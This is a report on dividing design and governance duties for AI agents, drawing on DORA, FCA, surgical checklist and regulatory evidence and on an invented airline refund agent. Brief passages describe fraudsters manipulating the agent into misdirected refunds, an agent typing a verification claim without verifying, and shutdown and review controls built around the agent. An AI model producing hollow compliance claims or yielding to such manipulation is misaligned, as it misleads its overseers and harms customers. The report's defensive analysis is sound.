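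Respondents answered questions about the main application they worked on. Two measures covered speed, namely how often the team releases changes and how long finished code takes to reach users. The other two were the time taken to restore service after an incident and the share of changes that damage the service and need a repair. DORA then sorted respondents with similar answers into four groups. The low performers, 12 per cent of the total, typically released a change between once a month and once every six months, and 46 to 60 per cent of their changes failed. In each of the other groups, the typical failure rate was between 0 and 15 per cent.

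The link with low performance comes partly from how performance was measured. A board that meets once a week makes changes wait, which lowers a team's speed score even if every decision the board makes is right. The result on failed changes is more informative, but the measure is coarse. The best answer covered failure rates from 0 to 15 per cent, so a board that halved its team's failure rate from 8 to 4 per cent would not have changed the team's answer.

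According to DORA, approval slows delivery, so teams save up changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to fail. The survey data supported this. Teams have a reason to save up changes if each one needs a lot of paperwork. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a Morgan Stanley manager as saying that an engineer counted 81 steps to create and approve the paperwork for a single line of code.

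High failure rates could also lead firms to add approval boards. Suppose a firm with an old, fragile payment system sees 30 per cent of its changes fail, and a new approval board cuts this to 20 per cent. Another firm runs a simple website with no board, and 5 per cent of its changes fail. A survey of the two would link boards with more failures, even though the board reduced them. DORA writes that organisations often respond to problems with releases by adding approvals. It checked for effects of industry, company size and respondents' experience, but not of how risky each system was to change.

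DORA recruited almost 1,000 people through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and acknowledges that they probably came from organisations already familiar with the methods it studies. The survey also relies on respondents' impressions, and Toby Weston, who describes running it at Deutsche Bank in the Team Topologies article, warns that experienced teams may rate themselves more harshly than novices do. Correlations from this kind of survey cannot support the claim by Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) in *Accelerate*, an earlier book on the same research programme, that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

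DORA recommends keeping control over changes by having a teammate review each one while the work is under way and using automated tests to catch mistakes early. An automated check might, for example, reject any change that raises computing costs above a set limit, even if a colleague has approved it. DORA's current guidance still calls for extra scrutiny of high-risk changes, and has boards coordinate teams and settle business trade-offs. The survey therefore provides evidence about who should check a change and when, but little about whether changes need checking at all.

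### Approval rates at financial firms

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, analysed firms' records of over a million changes that a sample of firms made to live systems in 2019, and added questionnaires and workshops. Change advisory boards approved 93 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, according to FinTech Futures' *More than 90% of UK's financial firms still rely on legacy tech*, and at some firms the board rejected nothing all year. Major changes nevertheless caused incidents 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for all changes. Both rates would fall within the best range that respondents could choose in DORA's survey.

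The FCA questioned whether the boards provide effective assurance. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes a tendency towards rubber-stamping, and notes that most firms had said they were confident in their own ability to assess major changes.

As with users' approvals of Claude Code's requests, a high approval rate alone does not prove that the review is useless, because it doesn't show what share of the bad changes the reviewers caught. Suppose boards review 1,000 major changes and reject 70. At the FCA's incident rate, about 35 of the 930 approved changes cause incidents. If all 70 rejected changes would have caused incidents, the boards caught two-thirds of the bad changes. If the rejected changes were no riskier than the approved ones, the boards caught about 3 out of 38.

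A board can also prevent failures without rejecting anything. Developers who expect it to ask how they would undo a change may prepare and test a rollback before they apply, and they may never submit their worst ideas. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports the FCA's suggestion that boards may act more as coordinators, keeping changes from interfering with each other, than as inspectors judging whether each is safe. To learn what its board contributes, a firm could record how often the board's questions lead a team to revise its plan, or test the board with a few deliberately flawed proposals.

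Such figures can easily mislead readers about the value of checks. Emergency changes, for example, often skip the usual checks, yet they were less likely to cause incidents than other changes. The FCA suggests this may be because staff are more alert to risk in an emergency, or because an incident is often already open when they make the change. In the second case, staff might record any new problem under the existing incident.

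Other parts of the review favour governance more than DORA's survey does. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year had a lower proportion of incidents from changes than firms with newer ones. This is also a correlation, and firms with older arrangements may be more stable for other reasons. Governance also covers much more than boards. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), the FCA listed heavy reliance on manual review among the practices that contribute to failure.

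The FCA also found higher success rates at firms that released changes often, automated the process and built their systems from small, separate services. Firms that relied heavily on old technology had more failures. These differences are largely matters of design. A small change to a separate service can do less damage than a large change to a system that everything depends on, and it is easier to undo. However, firms with simpler businesses may find it easier to work this way, so the review cannot show how much a bank would gain by copying them.

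### Two results for the surgical checklist

Hospitals count deaths and complications, which makes it easier to see whether a control has worked. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which staff confirm aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has received antibiotics. The checklist is an administrative measure in the hierarchy of controls.

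Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*. They recorded results in one to four operating rooms at each hospital before and after introducing the checklist, which took a week to a month. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, by David Urbach and colleagues (2014), studied a province that had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. The researchers compared outcomes over three months before each hospital adopted one with outcomes over three months afterwards. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of 13 studies, lists Ontario's sample as the largest.

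| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Sample before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | About 109,000 and 106,000 operations |
| How hospitals introduced the checklist | A local leader, staff training and changes to suit each site | Under a public reporting requirement |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
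| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The uncertainty range for the odds of death ran from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise, which makes a halving of deaths very unlikely but allows for a smaller benefit. If the measured fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

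The two studies' findings on deaths conflict less than they appear to from the headline figures. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, Haynes and colleagues found that deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been due to chance. The conflict over complications is harder to explain, because they fell from 10.3 to 7.1 per cent in those four hospitals but barely changed in Ontario. Haynes and colleagues used trained staff to look for complications, whereas the Ontario researchers relied on administrative records, which may miss many of them.

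The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape blamed poor implementation in an editorial that accompanied the Ontario study. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but Leape doubted that staff had done so. Each of the eight earlier hospitals had a local leader, support from its administration and information about its own weaknesses. The short follow-up in Ontario is not enough to explain the difference, because Haynes and colleagues resumed collecting data in the first week of use.

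Implementation probably matters, but this explanation cannot be disproved if every disappointing result is blamed on poor implementation. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a US study by Tillman and colleagues (2013) in which hospital staff received team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent, but infections overall and deaths did not change significantly. Even careful implementation may help only where there is a specific problem to fix.

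The results for individual hospitals in the 2009 study support that reading. The researchers tracked six basic safety steps. At one hospital, staff completed all six for about 94 per cent of patients both before and after the checklist arrived, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Better teamwork might explain this, as might chance or staff knowing that researchers were studying the results. At another, staff did not complete all six steps for any patient in either period, but complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent. The share of its patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. That hospital had 9 per cent of the patients but accounted for about a third of the overall fall in complications. The overall result stayed significant when the researchers left out any single hospital.

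Because delays were common on the wards, three of the eight hospitals had switched to giving antibiotics in the operating room, where the team could confirm they had been given before cutting. The checklist prompted this change, so part of its success may have come from reorganising the work.

### Demonstrating safety and producing it

Ontario's figures raise the possibility that a hospital can report nearly perfect compliance without making patients safer. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) define safety work as activities whose primary purpose is to manage safety, such as audits, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, which may or may not also prevent injuries.

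The blog post *Smoke screen safety* lists the four kinds of safety work that Rae and Provan distinguish. Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated safety work proves this to outsiders, and administrative safety work consists of setting and following rules. Physical safety work changes the work environment, and so comes closest to system design. The post argues that safety is about helping people deal with risk, not about any of these four kinds of work.

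*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on the first three kinds of safety work, had difficulty doing physical safety work within their organisations, and often could not state the objective of a task. Firms that make a governance team responsible for agents risk a similar result. A team that cannot change an agent's tools or permissions will probably produce policies and records, because those are what it controls. An ethnography can show how people spend their time, but not how many injuries they would prevent by spending it differently.

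A bank has to show regulators that someone other than the author approved each change. A board's minutes are one way to do that, but they aren't evidence that the changes were safe. DORA suggests that a teammate's recorded approval can meet the same requirement with less delay.

### What carries over to agents

Too many requests can overwhelm an approval board, just as they can overwhelm a person supervising an agent. DORA warns that when every change goes through the same process, reviewers cannot concentrate on the changes that need attention. Its finding about batches may also apply to agents. If approving each payment takes too long, a finance department might have its invoice agent submit 300 invoices as a single payment run. The supervisor would then approve little more than a total, and the firm would have much less review under the same approval rule.

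A firm can also comply fully with a rule and get no benefit from it. A log showing that a supervisor approved every payment is no better evidence of safety than Ontario's reports of checklist use, so the firm should compare the number of wrong payments before and after it introduces the rule. It should also find out what causes its own errors before copying another company's controls. If most come from duplicate vendor records, cleaning up the records could prevent more errors than requiring a second signature.

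A surgical team can stop for a minute before the first cut, with everyone who needs to speak already in the room, but an agent that makes thousands of tool calls a day cannot wait for a conversation before each one. Software can, however, check every call. After the eight hospitals adopted the checklist, staff still missed at least one of the six basic steps for 43 per cent of patients, whereas a symbolic guardrail applies its rule every time.

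Automatic checks can still turn into box-ticking. If an agent has to enter "bank details verified" before it pays an invoice, the model can produce those words without verifying anything. The check has value only if separate software compares the details with the vendor record.

Agents are also easier to experiment on than surgeons. Haynes and colleagues could not assign the checklist to operating rooms at random, because its use in one room would have influenced the others. A firm can run copies of the same agent on the same old invoices in a test system to compare loose design under strong controls with tight design under few controls. None of these studies of software, finance or surgery made that comparison.

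## How design and governance duties can be divided

Most organisations that deploy agents will need both design and controls, so somebody has to be responsible for each. Some laws and standards rank design above control and others only list the two, but they rarely specify who inside a firm should do the work.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it or puts it into use, from a deployer, which uses it. The amended Article 9(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the provider of a system the Act classes as high-risk to first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. The provider must then, where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for "risks that cannot be eliminated". Finally, it must give deployers information and, where appropriate,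 training. The remaining risk must be acceptable.

This is a design-first order, but it leaves providers a lot of room. "Design and development" could cover anything a provider builds, so a provider might count a built-in approval screen as design, even though the agent can still attempt the action. The article also does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Since the provider runs the risk management process, it will usually judge its own work.

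The European Commission's *Article 14* treats human oversight as a further safeguard, particularly for risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. Under it, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, and the Act does not rank these options. In every case, the provider has to work out the measures before the system goes on sale and supply a system that people can understand, override and stop. A provider that only told its customers to supervise the system carefully would probably fall short.

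Deployers mostly have governance duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 26 does not require deployers to redesign the system, but their reports can lead to a new design because Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks that appear in monitoring data after the system is on the market.

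Human oversight is one of the harder duties to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) explains that an assessor can compare documentation or accuracy with a set standard, but that this kind of check does not easily show whether oversight is effective. For example, an assessor can confirm that a firm has appointed an overseer without learning whether that person would notice a bad decision.

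None of the three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the standalone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives standards bodies time to publish detailed standards, and the law will presume that a provider following them complies. Those standards may clarify how much design work is "technically feasible", a term Article 9 does not define.

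### Machinery and the Singapore texts

ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety, puts the steps for reducing risk in a similar order. The designer first makes the machine inherently safe, then adds guards and other protective measures, and finally tells users about the remaining risks. A guard on a saw works without anyone's judgement, but the second step in the AI Act could include a person's approval. A provider could therefore follow the Act's order and still depend heavily on an attentive reviewer.

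Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, addresses agents directly in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Organisations should first ask whether a task suits an agent at all, since a fixed workflow may do it better, and then limit the agent's tools, autonomy and area of impact. IMDA advises them to "prefer deterministic rather than non-deterministic limits, and bound by design", and to add monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. The exception is risks that are hard to define in fixed rules, such as harmful content, for which a model-based safeguard may work best. If monitoring reveals an anomaly, the organisation should return to the first step and narrow the agent's limits if necessary. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance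 Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

One of IMDA's case studies follows this order. Dayos, a company that automates business software, scored each type of IT support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60 per cent of tickets alone, such as password resets. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the last 10 per cent, which include security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so it does not show how well these decisions turned out.

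The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including least privilege and human oversight. The report warns that basic architectural decisions become locked in at the design stage and that there can be far less opportunity to add meaningful controls after deployment. It still does not rank the principles, and it recommends defence in depth, in which several safeguards back each other up.

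The Consensus goes further than the other texts in dividing the work between companies. To apply least privilege, it recommends that the agent's developer limit permissions to the current task, the deployer decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and the cloud platform supply isolated environments. To inform decisions about release, outside evaluators should test the agent independently. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory because practice is still immature.

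| Text | Legal force | Treatment of design and control |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9(5) | Binding on providers of high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Ranks design first |
| AI Act, Article 14(3) | Same dates | Lists built-in and deployer-run oversight without ranking them |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Binding on deployers from the same dates | Assigns mostly controls |
| ISO 12100 | Voluntary standard for machinery | Ranks design first |
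| IMDA's framework | Voluntary guidance for agents | Ranks design first, with an exception for risks that fixed rules cannot define |
| Singapore Consensus | Expert synthesis | Lists both |

Agreement among the three texts that rank design first is weak evidence that this order works for agents. Lawmakers and standards bodies may all have taken it from the same safety engineering tradition, and none of the texts reports testing it.

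### From a written norm to a working limit

An engineer cannot turn a phrase such as "adequate mitigation" directly into code. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for translating such norms. It starts with an objective from a law, standard or company policy and rewrites it in seven parts:

*κ* = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, *φ*, *δ*, *ε*, *o*⟩.

Suppose an airline wants an agent to handle refunds, and its policy requires a person to approve large ones. The table shows how the airline could write that rule.

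| Part | Meaning | The airline's rule |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Who acts | The refund agent, for a customer who has logged in |
| *x* | Type of action | Issuing a refund |
| *r* | What the action affects | The airline's money |
| *φ* | Condition | The refund is more than €400 |
| *δ* | Decision | Send the request to a person |
| *ε* | Evidence | The approver's name and the time of approval |
| *o* | Accountable owner | The finance director, who set the limit |

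Filling in the table exposes gaps in a policy. For example, the rule "staff must supervise large refunds" does not specify what amount counts as large, what evidence is required or who is responsible.

The next step is to ask whether software can enforce the rule while the agent runs. Koch considers a runtime check suitable when the check must act before harm occurs, the software can observe the relevant facts, and the rule is precise and requires little ethical judgement. A check is also more useful if mistakes are hard to undo and its results are easy to record. The €400 rule meets these conditions, but a rule that refunds must be fair does not, because software cannot observe fairness and people disagree about it.

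Koch then assigns each requirement to one or more of four layers. The governance layer sets goals, thresholds and owners. The design layer limits tools, credentials and data. The runtime layer checks actions, and the assurance layer collects evidence through logs and audits. Ambiguous or high-impact cases go to a person by default. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, the rule that only approved vendors may receive orders belongs to both the design and runtime layers. The agent can see only a limited vendor directory, and software checks the vendor's ID before creating an order. For the requirement that supplier rankings be fair, Koch relies instead on the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

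Koch warns that runtime filtering alone usually cannot make an agent safe if it has broad tools and a poorly defined scope. If only one tool can issue refunds, the airline can put its check there. If the agent has an employee's full login, engineers have to find every screen and command that could move money, and missing one leaves a way around the check. In the AgentSys experiment, isolation stopped more attacks than checks did, which is consistent with Koch's warning.

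The method is conceptual. Koch relies on public summaries of the ISO standards and has not tested whether teams that use the method build safer agents. The translation can also reduce a broad requirement to a misleading number. An airline that defined fairness as refusing no more than 10 per cent of requests could meet the target while refusing the wrong people.

### An airline refund agent

The airline in this invented case receives 600 refund requests a day. The fare rules settle 570 of them, and 400 of those end in a payment. The remaining 30 requests require discretion, such as when a customer asks the airline to waive the rules after a death in the family.

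The airline decides what the agent will do before it compares products, as Whatcott recommends. A web form could calculate most refunds without a language model, so the head of customer service first has to explain why the job needs an agent. It needs one because many customers write without a booking number or ask about several trips at once. The airline therefore lets the agent read messages, find bookings and explain decisions, but the reservation system calculates refunds and the agent never chooses an amount. In the 30 discretionary cases, the agent gathers documents and recommends an answer, and a member of staff decides.

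The finance director then sets the limits. Past records show that 360 of the 400 daily payments are for €400 or less and average €125, so they total about €45,000. The agent may make these payments alone, up to €60,000 a day, and staff approve the other 40. Anyone who tricks the agent can cost the airline at most €60,000 in a day. But after a storm cancels dozens of flights, legitimate refunds could use up the whole amount by mid-morning. The finance director also has to name someone who can raise the cap, or customers will wait while managers work out who is allowed to do it.

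For permissions, the airline applies IMDA's rule of thumb that a user should not be able to give an agent more authority than the user has. The user here is a customer, so in each conversation the agent can open only that customer's bookings. Even if the customer persuades the agent to look up a stranger's itinerary, the agent cannot open it.

The table names the people responsible for each decision and the evidence they exchange.

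| Decision | Who decides | Who builds | Who checks independently | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to delegate | Head of customer service | Product team drafts the task description | Risk officer | Past requests, sorted by severity and reversibility |
| Refund limit | Finance director | Payments team | Internal audit | Past refund amounts, and a test showing that a €401 refund goes to a person |
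| Tool permissions | Head of customer service | Product team | Security team | A reason for each tool, and the results of attempts to exceed the permissions |
| Fixed rules | Fares manager | Reservation-system engineers | Test team | The written rules, with a test case for each |
| Escalation | Refunds manager | Product team | Internal audit | The share of planted bad cases that staff reject |
| Logs | Data protection officer | Product and payments teams | Internal audit | Twenty random refunds that auditors reconstruct from the logs alone |
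| Release | Head of customer service | Product team | Test team, with the risk officer able to block release | Test results and a pass mark set beforehand |
| Audit | Audit committee of the board | Internal audit | Outside auditor | Findings, each with an owner and a deadline |
| Shutdown | Duty manager | Payments team | Security team | Records of regular drills |

The payments team builds the refund limit so that the product team cannot loosen it by changing the agent. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* recommends a similar separation inside the software, where one layer proposes an action, another decides whether policy allows it, a third issues the authorisation and a checkpoint verifies it. The book is conceptual and reports no measurements of how well this works.

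Fixed rules cover the policies that the fares manager can state precisely. These may be most of the policies, as they were for the simulated airline in the Carnegie Mellon study. One rule allows only one refund per ticket. The engineers put it in the reservation system, so it applies to staff as well as the agent.

The airline fixes the pass mark before testing because the head of customer service, who proposed the agent, wants it to launch. Even if the agent handles 300 old refund cases without paying anyone wrongly, the airline can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. At 360 payments a day, that could still mean three or four wrong payments daily. The airline therefore starts the agent on a small share of requests and expands that share as evidence accumulates, in line with IMDA's advice to release agents gradually.

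Shutdown requires more planning than adding a stop button. The duty manager can stop the agent without asking anyone, but only the head of customer service can restart it. The payments team implements the stop by cancelling the agent's credentials in the payment system, where the agent cannot interfere. Article 14 would require a high-risk system to halt "in a safe state", and that standard is useful here too. The payment system has to both send the money and mark the ticket as refunded, or do neither, because a customer whose ticket was left unmarked could claim twice.

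Staff must also be able to take over. At five minutes each, 360 refunds a day would take 30 hours of work, or roughly four people's time. If the airline has cut those jobs, the duty manager will hesitate to press a button that leaves customers without refunds. A drill in which staff process a day's refunds by hand would reveal the shortage.

This agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, because the National Law Review's examples of Annex III uses do not include refunds. The airline should still record its reasoning. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that "it is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis, and that the answer depends on what the system is for and how the firm uses it. If the airline later used the agent to assess customers' creditworthiness, the classification could change. Since August 2026, the airline has also had to make clear to customers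 that they are dealing with a chatbot, according to the Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline*.

### A failure that changes the design

In the agent's sixth week, internal audit finds 14 refunds, worth €3,900 in total, that went to cards other than the ones used to buy the tickets. The product team had copied the refund screen that staff use, which has a field for a different card. Fraudsters with stolen customer logins told the agent that their old cards had expired. The refunds were all within the limit and followed the fare rules, so no check stopped them.

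The product team could add a model that judges whether each customer's story is plausible, but a determined fraudster could keep changing the story until it worked. The airline could instead remove the field, so that the tool can send refunds only to the original card. About 2 per cent of the agent's refunds, or seven a day, legitimately need a different card. Staff would spend about 70 minutes a day on these, at ten minutes each.

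The auditors send the 14 cases to the head of customer service, who orders the field removed. The finance director accepts the extra staff time. The security team then tries to redirect a refund and reports that it cannot. The test team reruns the old cases before release. The refunds manager adds an identity check to the manual process because fraudsters may now try the same story on staff.

This is how Davis and colleagues describe an engineer learning from failure, but here several people have to act. If the auditors could report only to the product team, the airline might have just added another line to the agent's instructions.

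### A failure that a control handles

The answer is different for discretionary cases. The airline receives about 900 of these a month, and an audit finds that the agent wrongly recommends a waiver in about 4 per cent of them, or 36, usually because it has accepted a document that does not support the customer's claim.

A fixed list of acceptable documents would prevent many of these errors but would also turn away bereaved customers whose countries issue a different kind of certificate. Taking the agent off these cases would prevent all 36 errors, but the agent saves staff six minutes per case, or 90 hours a month, and no money moves until someone approves its recommendation. The airline therefore keeps the agent's design and tests the people who review its recommendations.

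Over two months, the refunds manager plants 50 unjustified recommendations among the real ones, and staff reject 40. At that rate, about seven of the 36 monthly errors get through. The average waiver is €250, so these errors cost roughly €1,800 a month, which the finance director accepts in return for the time saved. If staff had rejected only 10, about 29 errors would get through each month, costing about €7,200, and the airline would have good reason to reconsider the design.

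With only fifty planted cases, the true share that staff catch could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds to nearly nine-tenths, and real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. The manager should also plant unjustified refusals, because the €1,800 leaves out the harm to a customer wrongly refused after a family death, and many such customers would never complain.

The airline removed the card field because the agent could do nearly all its work without it. But the agent has to read documents to be useful in these cases, so the airline has to rely on review.

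### Designers who check themselves

Designers know a system's weak points better than outsiders do, but they also share the assumptions behind it. The refund agent's product team saw the card field as a feature, so it would have tested whether the field worked without asking whether the agent should have it.

Large organisations do not always separate design and governance duties. In one of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore uses an agent to draft reports. A risk team advises on the agent's controls, but the team that designs and builds the agent also monitors it. This arrangement may be adequate for drafts that a professional reads before using them, but it would be harder to defend for an agent that pays people.

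A separate auditor adds little by only reading what the designers have written. The airline's auditors therefore need direct access to permission records, logs and a test copy of the agent. They also need someone who understands agents, which may mean hiring an outside evaluator. A practical division is for designers to test whether the agent does what they intended and for auditors to find out what else it can do.

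### Overseers who cannot change the design

The AI Act requires overseers to have authority, but the powers it describes concern the system's operation. An overseer can disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system. Nothing in Articles 14 or 26 lets that person remove a tool. IMDA's illustrative division of duties has a similar gap. Product teams define the design, while users take training, follow policies and report problems. A reviewer could keep correcting the same mistake without anyone being required to fix its cause.

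IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that governance specialists do not regard human oversight as a complete safeguard, because it depends on the overseer's knowledge, training and authority. The airline could give its reviewers more authority by letting them pause one type of refund without stopping the whole agent. In addition, if they reported the same fault three times in a week, the head of customer service would have five working days to change the design or explain in writing to the risk officer why not.

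Reviewers who see only failures may ask for restrictions that block many legitimate refunds, so the decision should stay with someone who is responsible for both losses and service. The auditors can later use the written explanation to judge whether that person dismissed a warning too easily.

### Small firms

A travel agency with five employees cannot assign a different person to each role in the airline's table. The owner may choose the agent, set its limits and approve exceptions. IAPP finds that teams often point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, but the chart of a firm this small would list the same person in several roles.

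The agency can get some independent checks from outside. Its bank can enforce a daily payment limit on a separate account, and its bookkeeper, who does not manage the agent, can compare refunds with bookings every week. The owner can also write down the limits before the trial starts, which makes it harder to relax them later without noticing.

Small firms have particular reason to prefer design measures, which need less daily attention than reviews. A low balance in the refund account limits a travel agency's losses even in a week when the owner is ill. If nobody has time to check the AI agent's exceptions, the agency should probably let it draft refunds and have a person make the payments. This saves less time than full automation, but the agency has less to gain from full automation than an airline because it handles fewer refunds.

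### Bought agents

IMDA warns that a customer may struggle to learn what information a vendor's agent relies on, what it infers from conversations and how it stores data. It advises customers to ask for a separate identity for each agent, access keys with narrow permissions, logs of tool calls, and disclosures about the agent's abilities. If the vendor cannot supply these, the customer should look for an alternative or narrow the agent's job.

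Most of the refund agent's limits would still apply if the airline bought the agent instead of building it. The airline would run the payment system that enforces the caps and the reservation system that holds the fare rules, and it would issue the agent's login. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that developers cannot enforce least privilege alone, because deployers control what agents can do in practice.

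But the airline could no longer investigate the causes of failures. After the card fraud, it could have used its own payment system to block payments to other cards, but it might never have learned why the agent believed the fraudsters. It also could not control when the underlying model changes. The contract should therefore require notice of updates, access to logs and enough time to rerun the old cases. It can also make the vendor pay for wrong refunds, though no contract can undo a leak of customers' data.

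Agents that work across several vendors' products are harder to limit, because no vendor has tested the whole combination. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, restricts agents in bought software to that vendor's own platform by default. This limits how far an error can spread but also rules out some useful work, such as an agent that reads a complaint in one product and corrects the invoice in another.

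The airline has the least control when one vendor supplies the agent, the booking records and the payment system. Its caps and permissions are then settings in the vendor's product, which it relies on the vendor to enforce. The airline can test these settings from outside, for example by asking for a refund above the limit. If a test fails and the vendor will not fix the fault, the airline can still return to the first decision in its table and choose not to delegate refunds to that agent.
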